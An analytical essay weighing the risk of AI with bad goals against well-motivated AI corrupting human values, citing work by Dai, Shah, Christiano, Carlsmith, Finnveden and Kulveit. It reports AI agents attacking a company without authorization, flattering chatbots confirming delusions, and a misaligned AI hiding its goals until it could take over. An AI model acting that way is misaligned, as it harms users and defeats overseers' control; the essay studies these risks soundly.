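Even an exact count wouldn't show how many people became ill because of a chatbot. Some people in any group of 800 million would be psychotic or manic in a given week, so researchers would need the rate among similar people who don't use chatbots. Illness may also lead to heavy use. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* reports a survey in which people at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using generative AI several times a day.

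A chatbot may also reinforce a delusion that something else started. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the London clinicians Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man whose chatbot seemed to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice during a manic episode brought on by drugs or another substance. The review *Characterizing the spiral* concludes that no reported case has established that AI caused a delusion. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual.

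Even a proven causal link would be only indirect evidence for Dai's claim. Delusions are false beliefs that can change what people care about, as when someone leaves their family to pursue an imaginary mission. But they affect a small minority, and relatives and doctors can often see that something is wrong. A change in values that ruined the future would have to spread much more widely, and people might not recognize it as a problem.

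### Traces in language and opinion

If AI were changing values across a society, people's writing might show it. Sharma and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by Anderson and colleagues and by Padmakumar and He, which found that working with AI can make people's ideas or writing more alike. They also mention a statistical analysis of sudden changes in the language of British parliamentary speeches. Its author inferred that members of Parliament were almost certainly using ChatGPT to write some speeches.

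None of this shows a change in values. A politician can let an AI write a speech without changing position, and two people can use the same phrases to defend opposite views. Even a real convergence of opinion might be good if it happened because more people were learning the same facts. Qiu and colleagues' analysis of ChatGPT conversations found some signs of a narrower range of concepts, but this doesn't show a change in values either.

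The strongest evidence comes from the experiments with biased writing assistants, whose suggestions changed writers' opinions as well as their text. If millions of people write with an assistant that leans slightly one way, their opinions may shift in the same direction. But those experiments measured attitudes on specific issues, shortly after one writing task. Nobody has yet studied whether shared wording leads to shared opinions and then changes what people ultimately care about.

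Convergence could matter even if each person changed very little, because it makes people's mistakes less independent. Suppose a million people each misjudge a moral question by about 1 unit in a random direction, and the assistant they all use shifts all their judgments by 0.1 in the same direction. The random errors nearly cancel, leaving an average error of around 0.001, but the assistant's error remains 0.1, about 100 times as large.

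Sharma and colleagues suggest that society could also drift without anyone's values changing. Teams of people and AI may produce work faster than people working alone, and so push those people out of the market. If the teams' work expresses values that their human members don't hold, a growing share of a society's culture and economy will reflect values that nobody chose. The Claude data don't test this prediction.

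### Incidents and slow changes

The recent evidence on badly behaved AI is easier to recognize. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorization. OpenAI also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. More reassuringly, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". This evidence also falls far short of the catastrophe in Dai's comparison. An agent can break rules because it is too focused on an assigned task, so an unauthorized attack doesn't prove that it has lasting goals of its own, let alone that it could take over the world.

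But an attack happens at a particular time, usually leaves computer records, and has a victim with reason to complain. Investigators can compare what the agents did with what they had permission to do. They have no such standard for a slow change in values, and the people it affects may be content. Delusions are much more conspicuous, but *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* observes that even their risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time.

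Surveys could also take years to reveal a change. Suppose AI reduces the share of people who care strongly about future generations by half a percentage point a year, starting from about 50%, and pollsters question 1,000 people each year. The difference between two such polls has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so it would take about nine years for the latest poll to differ clearly from the first. By then, nearly everyone might be using AI, leaving few non-users to compare them with.

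This makes the evidence for the two risks lopsided. Suppose bad goals, where they exist, have a 90% chance each year of causing a visible incident, while value corruption, where it exists, has a 10% chance of leaving a visible sign. If both problems exist, incidents will on average appear in nine times as many years as signs of corruption, even if the problems are equally serious. A year with no visible evidence is also less reassuring about corruption. Someone who began by giving each problem a 50% chance of existing should lower that to about 9% for bad goals after such a year, but only to about 47% for corruption.

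Developers' fixes could widen the gap, because removing only the influence that someone notices leaves the influence that is harder to notice. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days because the flattery was so obvious. It might have kept a model that flattered people more skillfully, and users might have thanked the company for keeping it.

The bias doesn't always favor Dai's side of the comparison. The public record may also understate the risk from an AI with bad goals, since a capable one could avoid visible incidents until it was in a position to succeed. And the difficulty of detecting value corruption is no evidence that it is happening, because the record would look much the same if AI had no effect on people's values.

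## Past changes in values and what could make a bad one permanent

Records of how people use AI go back only a few years, while values have been changing for thousands. AI caused none of those past changes, but Shah and Dai both looked to them for clues about what AI might do, and they formed different expectations.

### Shah's argument from the record

Their exchange took place in the comments under an article by Asya Bergal, which explained why Shah was relatively optimistic about AI. Shah imagined giving every person a somewhat superintelligent AI assistant that was sincerely trying to help. He leaned towards thinking things would go well by default, though he was uncertain.

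Shah argued that life has broadly improved over time, so the natural prediction is that it will continue to. When people try things that go badly, they learn from them. They also tend to avoid risks, and groups seem even more cautious than individuals, so he thought it unlikely that people would try something that led directly to an existential catastrophe.

He then considered harm that nobody intends. A newspaper that refuses to print scandal may lose its readers to one that does, until only scandalous papers are left. Shah replied that this kind of selection pressure has existed for a long time without causing an existential catastrophe. AI might speed up change so much that people couldn't adapt, but this didn't happen in the Industrial Revolution. He still found this possibility more plausible than the others he had discussed.

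Caution and learning work best when people can see the danger. A government that hears a new reactor might explode has an obvious reason to delay it. The forester was content with her spruce trees, so she saw nothing to correct.

In another discussion under the same article, a researcher suggested to Shah that people might notice an AI was deceptive and then wrongly believe they had fixed it. It would take only one person in charge of a big team to make that mistake. Shah hoped that shareholders, governments, laws and public opinion would restrain such a person. These restraints are less reassuring when the problem is a change in values, because the values of shareholders, lawmakers and voters may have changed in the same way.

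### Moral collapse and recovery

Dai gave Shah two essays by Devin Helton as contrary evidence and pointed him to the parts about tyranny in Maoist China and a "madness spiral". In a separate discussion, Dai mentioned the "purity spirals" of the past, in which members of a group try to outdo each other in devotion and the standard grows more extreme.

During the Cultural Revolution, which Mao Zedong launched in 1966, students beat and humiliated their teachers, and some children denounced their parents. After Mao died in 1976, his successors arrested leading radicals and reversed many of the movement's policies. In 1981, the Communist Party condemned the Cultural Revolution as a grave error. Some former Red Guards, the young militants who had carried out many of the attacks, have since apologized publicly.

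This history partly supports both sides. Loyalties to parents and teachers gave way within months, much faster than Shah's picture of steady improvement would suggest. But the country turned away from the movement within about 15 years, which fits his point about learning from failure. It is also unclear how much people's values changed, because a student who joined out of fear of becoming the next victim may have hated taking part.

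The mind-modifying AI that Dai had asked Shah to imagine might have prevented this recovery. Suppose a sincere Red Guard in 1967 worries that her faith in Mao might weaken, and asks an AI to make sure it never does. If the AI complies, she can't be among those who apologize decades later. China's recovery depended partly on people like her being able to change their minds.

Shah stayed optimistic about the future, although he called a drift in values "nigh-inevitable" among well-intentioned leaders who rise to power in a highly authoritarian regime. Dai thought internal checks could sometimes prevent this drift, but suspected they were fragile and might last only until someone tried hard to take absolute power. They agreed that power can corrupt people who mean well, and disagreed mainly about how well societies would recover once they had advanced AI.

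### Why survival so far is weak evidence

Opinion polls give some idea of how fast values can change without AI. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who approved of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021, an average of about 1.4 percentage points a year. This is a change in only one attitude, and most people would call it an improvement.

A harmful attitude could spread at the same speed. If nobody held it at first and people took ten years to recognize the harm and start resisting, about 14% of them would hold it by then. If it spread ten times as fast, everyone would hold it after about seven years, and nobody would be left to start resisting. A society that had survived many of the slower changes might not recover from the faster one.

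A rough calculation shows how little risk a long record without a permanent collapse of values can rule out. Suppose the record covers 300 generations, each an independent trial with the same unknown risk. A standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the risk per trial at about 3/n after n trials without a failure, at the usual 95% confidence level, which here is 1% per generation. If AI compressed 20 generations of change into one, the total risk could be as high as 18%. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible risk level as equally likely, puts the total at about 6%.

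Neither figure is an estimate of the danger from AI. Both rest on the assumption that AI would only speed up a familiar process, and the past is even less informative about a new one. The record also can't include a case in which humanity went extinct, because nobody would be here to describe it.

The Industrial Revolution is a closer comparison, but the beginning of farming is a less comforting one. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a report on how long AI could keep values from changing, suggests that farming made people live closer together, which favored hierarchical government. This shift probably made people more accepting of hierarchy and less attached to equality. People who prefer equality might see this as a harmful change that lasted thousands of years.

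One participant in a discussion of AI persuasion saw little reason for people to be happy with whatever values the next technologies happen to make attractive, if technology helps determine which values attract people. If values changed for the better under past technologies, that may be due in large part to what those technologies required of people.

### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2024 talk that culture is already going wrong, even without AI. The online post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarizes and criticizes the talk.

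Hanson thinks that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. In the past, there were many separate cultures, and war and famine destroyed those that worked badly. Over the last couple of centuries, they have merged into a few very large ones, and war and famine have become less common. Cultures still change, but very little now weeds out changes that make them less able to survive. Hanson sees falling birth rates as a result and warns that "there's going to be hell to pay".

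He expects several centuries of shrinking population and little innovation. Meanwhile, groups with many children, such as the Amish, could come to dominate. He says the Amish population doubles every 20 years. At that rate, a group of 400,000 people would grow to about 410 million in 200 years.

The post objects that this looks like selection working as it should, because a more adaptive culture replaces a less adaptive one. The losses Hanson describes, such as the loss of liberal values, are bad only to people who already hold those values. If so, Hanson could say that illiberal groups are having more children and that this is bad, without any theory of cultural evolution.

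Hanson replied in the comments that people value things about their culture that a very different replacement would lose, and that Romans who loved their culture should have wanted to prevent its fall. He takes an outside view to show people that their culture is under threat, and says the fall of such a global culture would probably cause widespread destruction. Another commenter offered a defense that doesn't depend on liberal values. Without variety and selection, a culture may accumulate faults, as a species accumulates harmful mutations, and become worse at achieving whatever its members want.

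Others doubted the forecast, arguing that birth rates could recover, or that large Amish communities could split and produce liberal offshoots. One commenter questioned whether a smaller population would innovate much less. Hanson answered that it would, according to the best models and data.

Shah treats selection pressure as a danger that humanity has survived so far, while Hanson thinks it kept cultures working and that people have now lost much of its protection. If Hanson is right, humanity's long survival depended on conditions that no longer hold, which weakens Shah's argument.

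Hanson's argument gives less support to Dai's comparison. He said that the decline he expects is not existential, because humanity would survive and civilization could later recover. He also judges a culture mainly by whether it can sustain itself rather than by whether its values are good. One reader of his blog suggested that if human cultures have become maladaptive, a new AI culture might be the only way for intelligence to continue. Such a culture could meet Hanson's standard by sustaining itself, yet contain nothing that people care about.

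### What has ended bad values in the past

Even a terrible change of values is recoverable if people can later undo it, so Dai's claim holds only if something stops them from doing so. Finnveden and colleagues examine what has brought down governments that meant to last and how advanced AI could remove each of these causes.

| Source of change | Past example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
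| Foreign intervention | Nazi Germany planned for a thousand years and lost a war after twelve | A world government, or a similarly dominant alliance |
| Aging and death | New leaders bring different views | AI that doesn't age, or medicine that stops human aging |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A group so dominant that no invention lets a rival overtake it |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers take part in a coup or allow it to happen | Loyal AI in place of soldiers and officials |

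It is uncertain how much leaders' deaths contribute to changes in values. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that new leaders succeeding old ones were by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. This fits what happened after Mao. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which indicates that the average dictator would have held power only four years longer without aging. Most dictators evidently fall for other reasons, so longer lives alone wouldn't make their values permanent.

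Caplan also argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. People in a world with only one system would have no such comparison.

### How AI could hold values in place

Finnveden and colleagues argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and let that institution defend itself, it could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

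Suppose the world's governments adopt a charter based on the principle that only people who already exist can be wronged. The governments and the AI systems that carry out the charter all mean well, but the principle is mistaken, and future generations suffer as a result.

The institution first has to preserve what the charter means. Written words do this badly. For example, nobody can ask the writers of the Bible what they would have thought of a technology invented long after they died. With AGI, the governments could store a whole mind that had discussed the charter with them at length and could apply it to cases they had never imagined.

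Stored data can decay, but computers can correct the errors by comparing several copies and using the version most of them share. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of recording a particular digit wrongly, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%. Engineers have much more efficient methods, and if copies were spread around the world, no local disaster would destroy them all.

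The institution then needs staff who will follow the charter. Human officials have ambitions and doubts of their own, but AI systems might not. Relying on AI systems requires solving the alignment problem, though Finnveden and colleagues think that solving an easier version would be enough. The systems need only be about as capable as people, and they can be slow and expensive because a dominant institution could ban competing ones. Their values can also differ slightly from the founders'.

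AI systems that learn about the world might gradually change their values. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind whenever a hard question arose. It could give several copies the evidence in different orders and compare their answers. It could also reset its systems often and have less experienced ones supervise those that had learned more. It could keep the copies from hearing any argument that kept changing their minds and, in the extreme case, stop all progress in philosophy.

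Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. With far more AI systems than any opponent, it could watch for people building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving to settle in space.

In the example, these safeguards would protect the mistake. Two centuries later, a philosopher might find a convincing argument that future generations matter. An AI that accepted it would appear to be malfunctioning, so its supervisors would reset it. Even if the argument were sound, the institution would have no way to treat it differently from any other cause of drift.

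Making human values permanent would require loyal AI, which also affects Dai's comparison. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if people deploy powerful AI without solving alignment, misaligned systems will probably end up ruling the world. Human values are therefore most likely to become permanent if AI is well-motivated. Solving alignment reduces the risk from AI with bad goals, but it also gives people a way to make their own mistakes last.

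### What could undo it

*AGI and Lock-in* mainly addresses what is possible rather than what is likely. Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing information and defending an institution solid, but they are less sure that AI values can be kept stable. They know of no specific, credible objection to complete stability, but they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. If AI values are as mixed with habits and intuitions as human values seem to be, learning new facts could shift them. A goal may also change if the concepts used to state it change meaning.

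They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve it by letting everything stagnate, though this might mean giving up economic growth and new technology. Over billions of years, the institution would have to leave Earth, and it could meet a more powerful alien civilization. Eventually, it would run out of usable energy.

A more hopeful possibility is that moral truth exists and careful thinkers reliably find it. If so, institutions with very different starting values might all come to agree, and the guardians of a flawed charter would correct it unless they refused to do philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and it would make their claim false for institutions that kept doing philosophy.

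Another obstacle, which they consider more serious than the cost, is getting the world's major powers to agree on anything. But AI could also help them agree. Rivals who don't trust each other could design AI systems that represent a compromise between them and give those systems the power to enforce it.

Stability could also come in stages. A government might first try to prevent upheaval for a few decades, which could seem prudent if AI made wars and changes of power happen much faster. It could then extend the arrangement to a few centuries, and later to much longer, perhaps without anyone ever deciding to make their values permanent.

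Some lasting institutions would be good. People might want to protect basic human rights forever, or prevent anyone from locking in worse values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every change except those its members endorse, for example through democratic votes or moral reflection. This would help only if the votes and reflection were sound. If an AI had already corrupted how people think about ethics, the institution would carry out their corrupted conclusions.

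### Whether people would choose to fix their values

Shah didn't expect many people to lock in their values explicitly. Dai replied that people already gain status by showing loyalty to a cause, and asked why they wouldn't use AI to show more of it. He also asked whether the AI would understand that someone who asked for "more faith" might not want to lose the ability to change their mind.

Shah fully expected people to ask AI for help in competing for status. But different values bring status at different times, and his example was a shift from atheism to anti-racism. Someone who had locked in the values admired ten years ago would be stuck with them when fashions changed, so locking in one's values is a bad way to pursue status in the long run.

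Dai thought most people don't plan that far ahead. They would see a few members of their group lock in their values and win admiration, then copy them to avoid falling behind. This could happen gradually, as people asked AI for one small change after another, or in a sudden wave. Shah said he broadly agreed with Dai's points and that they disagreed mostly about the probabilities.

The drawback Shah described may also be part of the attraction. A promise shows more devotion the harder it is to break, so one that closes off every future alternative shows a great deal. People have long admired lifelong religious vows for this reason. But most people who admire such vows don't take them, and those who do can usually leave. A group might honor its few permanent believers without many others joining them.

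*Risks from AI persuasion* describes a pressure that doesn't depend on status. Ideologies tend to grow if they encourage their followers to keep their beliefs and spread them. At present, these efforts often fail because children rebel and converts lose interest. Persuasive AI could make them fail less often. Parents who feared that someone else's AI would manipulate their children would have more reason to let the children see only what fits the family's beliefs.

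*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, a short piece of speculative fiction, describes AI helping people preserve false beliefs indefinitely, in self-reinforcing cycles. It leaves open whether AI systems that defend bad beliefs could outmatch those that offer better ones.

Even a slow trend could matter if nobody reversed it. Suppose 1% of the people who can still change their minds fix their values each decade, and their descendants or AI systems keep those values. After 500 years, about 40% of the population would have fixed values. But those values might differ widely. Finnveden and colleagues count values as locked in globally only when no powerful group is likely to adopt values outside a range much narrower than before. A world permanently divided among a thousand ideologies could be a disaster, but its people wouldn't all share the same mistaken values.

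Ordinary people's reluctance would offer little protection if a small group controlled most of the world's AI. Finnveden and colleagues note that some past authoritarian leaders seem to have wanted lasting influence, but they also acknowledge that perhaps almost no one would want an institution that its own founders could never change.

### Culture that no longer needs people

Humans could also lose control over values without anyone trying to make them permanent. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen as AI replaces people throughout the economy, culture and government, even if no AI tries to seize power. They say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

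Their account of culture treats ideas, customs and beliefs as variants that survive if people pass them on. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and ways of settling disputes do. Others spread by force or by exploiting people's weaknesses. But all have needed living people to carry them, which has limited how much harm they could do. The Shakers, for example, a Christian group that forbade its members to have children, once numbered in the thousands and now have only a handful of members.

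AI could remove this limit. If AI systems wrote a sect's hymns, answered questions about its teachings and recruited new members, the teachings could keep spreading even as the believers died out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideologies hostile to human life could therefore last longer and do more damage than any in the past.

They expect the change to come in stages. AI already suggests phrases and produces songs, pictures and stories. It also offers patience and affection that people can't easily get from each other, which gives them a good reason to use it. As more of culture passes through AI, avoiding it puts people at a disadvantage, much as going to court without a lawyer does. Eventually, AI systems could make up much of the audience too. Ideas would then survive partly because they are easy for AI systems to understand and pass on, whether or not they are good for people.

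Kulveit and colleagues see an early sign of this in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so the character entered the text that developers use to train later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behavior in models from other companies. The harm has been small, and although the example shows that AI can help a cultural pattern survive, it doesn't show such a pattern changing what people value.

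AI could also make culture change too fast for people to learn to recognize new dangers, as they slowly did with spam, online propaganda and addictive games.

In the milder outcome, human culture would flourish but have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which remain marginal in the countries around them even though their artists have better tools and larger audiences than before. In the worst outcome, AI systems would produce culture mainly for each other, and people could neither understand it nor benefit from it.

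### Why the economy and the state might not correct it

If culture became harmful today, people could stop paying for it or elect a government to restrain it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken both responses. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of the country's income for over a century. Boycotts work mainly because people have money to withhold, and most people earn that money by working. If AI did the work, boycotts and strikes would lose much of their force.

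Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries funded by oil, where rulers depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing could be in a similar position. It would have less to fear from protests, and there would be no human officers who might refuse an order.

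Using one institution to repair another can make things worse. If people ask the state to protect them from harmful AI culture, they give it more control over what they read and hear, at a time when the state is coming to depend on them less. If voters instead gain more power over the state, any corruption of their values will affect the government more directly. A company that profits from harmful culture can also use its money to influence voters and lawmakers.

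This would explain how a bad change could last without a world government or a founding charter. But losing power is different from losing good values, because a population could keep its values and have no way to act on them. So only part of the risk that Kulveit and colleagues describe supports Dai's claim, mainly the part in which an AI-driven culture changes what people care about.

The argument also depends on how competition would work. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who keep people in charge to lose out to those who hand control to AI. Christiano's more hopeful proposal for separating deliberation from competition assumes that people can leave the competing to their AI systems. Finnveden and colleagues consider it possible that aligned AI systems will be equally good at gaining resources whatever their final goals are. If so, a community with humane values wouldn't have to give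 up those values to keep pace. The hopeful view is weaker if supervising AI slows it down, because people would then have to choose between staying competitive and checking what their AI was doing.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel questions the idea of losing control in another way, arguing that humanity has never controlled its own future. Nobody decided, for example, that farming should lead to kings and armies. This makes losing control less of a break with the past than it sounds, but it doesn't remove the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe. Kings still needed farmers to feed their armies, so they had a reason not to let all the farmers starve.

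He has also observed that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyze. A danger can seem large just because nobody understands it well enough yet to rule it out. Gradual disempowerment could well be one of these dangers, since the case for it rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that would make it easier to test, such as the share of popular culture that people create and the share of major business decisions that AI makes.

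## Estimates of the two risks and why they differ

Without measurements like these, anyone comparing the two risks has to rely mostly on judgment. Dai, Christiano and Shah have each given numerical estimates. The risks are about equal by one comparison and differ by a factor of 100 by another, partly because the estimates cover different things.

### The figures side by side

In 2018, Christiano thought misalignment would destroy perhaps 20% of the future's value if superhuman AI arrived within 20 subjective years, and he put the chance of that arrival at more than one in three. Using one-third gives an expected loss of about 6.7%, or roughly 0.3% for each of the 20 years. Dai replied to this estimate by putting both risks above 20%.

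In 2021, Shah estimated that misalignment was 100 times as likely as AI persuasion to be an existential problem, though he called his numbers "very fake". Dai, who put the ratio between 1 and 5, found this extreme. He asked whether a 10% risk from misalignment would then mean a risk of only 1 in 1,000 from persuasion, and Shah said that was about right.

Christiano published a fuller set of guesses in 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and saw another 15% chance that the future would be ruined without a takeover or mass death.

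| Estimate | Condition | What it counts | Bad goals | The other risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | Superhuman AI within 20 subjective years | Average share of the future's value lost | About 20% | No figure |
| Dai, 2018 | The same | Existential risk | Above 20% | Above 20%, for value corruption by well-motivated AI |
| Shah, 2021 | None stated | Catastrophes that solving this one problem would have prevented | About 10% | About 0.1%, for AI persuasion |
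| Dai, 2021 | None stated | Only the ratio between the risks | 1 to 5 times the other risk | AI persuasion |
| Christiano, 2023 | People build AI that makes human labor obsolete | Irreversible ruin, mostly within ten years | 22%, for AI takeover | 15%, for several other kinds of ruin |

Only Dai's 2018 figure is an estimate of the risk that well-motivated AI corrupts human values. Shah's figure for persuasion includes the risk from people who deliberately use AI to manipulate others, which Dai had listed as a separate problem. It leaves out corruption that involves no persuasion, such as the widower's growing attachment to his AI companion. All five estimates were made before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted outside their assigned tasks.

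The estimates also make different assumptions about what people will do to protect themselves. Christiano's 22% allows for realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. He put the chance at about 50% with no effort, though he doubted that "no effort" has a clear meaning. Shah's ratio assumed no help from longtermists, people who prioritize protecting the far future. These different assumptions can greatly change the comparison. If two risks would each be 50% with no effort, and people work on only one of them until it falls to 22%, the neglected risk is more than twice as large.

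### What Christiano's 15% includes

Christiano gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. He attributed 22 percentage points of this to AI takeover, meaning a world governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people. Another 9 points are for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war. The last 15 cover every other way things could go wrong while technology changes quickly, and his examples were "driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia, making unwise commitments".

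The 15% therefore covers more than value corruption. It would include a dictator who used loyal AI to stay in power forever, even if nobody's values changed. It would also include two governments that committed to threats and then had to carry them out. Driving ourselves crazy is the example closest to Dai's concern, but Christiano didn't say how much of the 15% it makes up.

That share largely determines whether his figures support Dai. If a third of the 15% came from well-motivated AI corrupting people's values, that risk would be 5% and takeover would be about 4.4 times as likely, which is within the range of ratios Dai gave in 2021. If the share were a tenth, takeover would be about 15 times as likely, and if it were a hundredth, about 147 times, a higher ratio than even Shah's.

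The 15% also becomes larger if we assume that alignment has succeeded. Christiano's estimates give a 31% chance of takeover or mass death from other causes, which leaves 69%. Ruin of the remaining kinds takes up 15 of those 69 points, so his estimates imply a chance of about 22% that humanity ruins its future even if it gets past the better-known dangers. This conditional figure is more useful for deciding what to worry about after solving alignment. The 15% is better for comparing the problems today, because a takeover could come first and leave well-motivated AI no chance to corrupt anyone.

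One reader noticed that Christiano seemed to rate the danger of people "going crazy" about as highly as the danger of takeover. Another reader instead assigned 33% to futures that fit none of his categories, and divided the rest among takeover, catastrophic misuse of AI and a good outcome. Value corruption has no category of its own here, so it could fall only within the 33% or go unnoticed among the good outcomes.

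This reader was more skeptical than Christiano of catastrophes without a takeover, because he thought the world was very robust and would take active effort to derail. Christiano agreed only about extinction. He thought the world was less robust against takeover and other failures, because they have "no outer feedback loop keeping things on the rails". Hunger prompts a society to plant more food, but a society whose values go wrong need not be prompted to correct them.

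Some related dangers also mix categories. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has warned of "industrial dehumanization", in which industries run by AI gradually stop serving human needs. As with gradual disempowerment, a probability for that outcome would mostly reflect the chance that people lose power, not the chance that their values change.

### Christiano's chain of steps

In 2018, Christiano sketched a case for worry that starts from the idea that the values people pursue are very sensitive to changes in their surroundings. He gave three reasons this might be bad. Perhaps people care mostly about their own particular values, so even the ordinary changes of the past were a problem. Perhaps human values can withstand natural kinds of change but not new kinds. Or perhaps people should accept ordinary changes, since they have benefited from earlier ones, but have no such reason to accept new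 kinds.

If values are this sensitive, the changes within one generation might reduce the value of the future by 50%. Christiano gave a "perhaps 50%" chance that AI would speed up the changes that cause such drift far more than it would speed up understanding of how to prevent it. In that case, several generations' worth of change could happen before people understood prevention much better than they did when they built the AI. Research done now could matter a great deal if a better understanding was possible beforehand and people would use it.

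One of the two 50% figures is a loss of value and the other is a probability. Multiplying them gives an average loss of 25%, more than the 20% Christiano attributed to misalignment. But this assumes that every other step is certain, and he gave no probabilities for those steps.

An estimate of the risk also requires the probability that values are as sensitive as assumed in the argument and the probability that nobody prevents or reverses the damage. The table shows the average loss when these two probabilities are equal. The last column covers the case where three generations of drift each halve the remaining value, leaving an eighth.

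| Probability of each unstated step | Average loss, one generation of drift | Average loss, three generations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 35% |
| 70% | 12% | 21% |
| 50% | 6% | 11% |
| 20% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.25% | 0.4% |

Someone who thinks both steps are very likely would estimate a loss as large as Christiano's figure for misalignment, while someone who thinks both are unlikely would estimate one about 80 times smaller. The table covers the whole range of disagreement between Dai and Shah, and the evidence from experiments and deployed systems is too weak to rule out any of its rows.

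The number of generations also affects whether the loss counts as an existential catastrophe. Three generations of drift would lose seven-eighths of the future's value, which is a catastrophe, but one generation would lose exactly half, which falls just short. If each unstated step has a 50% probability, the probability of a catastrophe is 12.5% with three generations and zero with one, although the average loss with one generation is still 6%.

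Christiano's own doubts were about the last part of the chain, because he thought people who cared about drift could already protect themselves by reflecting in isolation. Dai had given him reasons to doubt this, but Christiano didn't find them probable enough "per economic doubling, say". Measuring risk per doubling can make it look small. A 1% risk each time the economy doubles comes to about 10% over ten doublings, which make the economy roughly a thousand times larger, and to about 40% over fifty. If AI makes the economy grow very fast, many doublings could happen within one lifetime.

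### The danger of multiplying many steps

The case for worrying about bad goals also depends on a series of claims. Christiano described four: AI built with present knowledge probably wouldn't be trying to do what people want, sufficiently capable AI would shape the future according to its own intentions, people may not learn enough before they can build such AI, and they may build it anyway.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability of each step in a similar argument, assuming the earlier steps held. He gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power. He gave an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build it, and a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still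 look attractive to use. He put the chance that some of these systems would seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage at 65%, and the chance that this would permanently disempower nearly everyone at 40%.

These five numbers multiply to 5.4%. Multiplying by a sixth, the probability that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, lowers the total to about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The original 5% allows for the possibility that nobody can build such AI by 2070. Assuming someone can, the estimate rises to about 8%, still well below the 20% that Dai gave for bad goals under a different condition.

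Nobody seems to have published a comparable set of probabilities for value corruption. If someone did, Carlsmith's warnings about his own numbers would apply. One is that people struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, so they treat the steps as more independent than they are. Suppose there is a 50% chance that human values are easily corrupted and a 50% chance that nobody repairs the damage. If the steps are independent, the chance of both is 25%. But if values are that easily corrupted, few people might want the damage repaired. If that raises the second probability to 80%, the chance of both is 40%.

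The estimate can also depend on how many steps someone divides the argument into. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so each extra step tends to lower the total probability. Four steps at 70% each give 24%. If a more careful writer splits each step in two and still gives every step 70%, the total falls to under 6%, although the danger is the same. Combining steps can cause the opposite error, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong.

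Carlsmith also noted that his total was a lower bound, even for the kind of catastrophe he was considering, because it could happen even if some of his steps were false. Likewise, human values could decay permanently even if Christiano's third step were false and AI sped up drift and the understanding of drift equally. A low probability for one chain of steps therefore doesn't show that the overall risk is low.

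### Shah's reasons for a small number

Shah thought the case for a catastrophe from AI persuasion was speculative and required several things to go wrong. People would have to choose to make AI very persuasive, when they could be "retiring to live in luxury in small insular subcommunities". The AI would have to be better at persuading people than at defending them from persuasion, or people would have to refuse that defense. The result would also have to be bad enough to ruin the future.

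If each of these three steps has a 10% chance, the combined risk is Shah's 1 in 1,000. With 20% for each step, the risk is 0.8%, and with 50%, it is 12.5%. Later experiments showing that AI can out-argue experts provide evidence about how capable a persuasive AI would be, but little about the defense and none about whether the damage would be permanent.

The accidental corruption that Dai described in 2018 also doesn't require Shah's first step. For example, nobody chose to make the doctor's AI persuasive. But accidental corruption does require other conditions, most importantly that an AI with good motives fails to notice the harm, so its probability could be higher or lower than the probability for persuasion.

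His next reason was that persuasion is one of many possible risks. He thought that if he discussed the subject with many people as much as he had with Dai, he would end up with between 10 and 300 other risks that seemed about as large and as plausible. He counted a catastrophe as due to AI persuasion only if solving persuasion, with everything else unchanged, would have prevented it. He said that risks defined this way exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Each could then have a probability of at most about 1 in 10 if there were 10 such risks, or 1 in 300 if there were 300.

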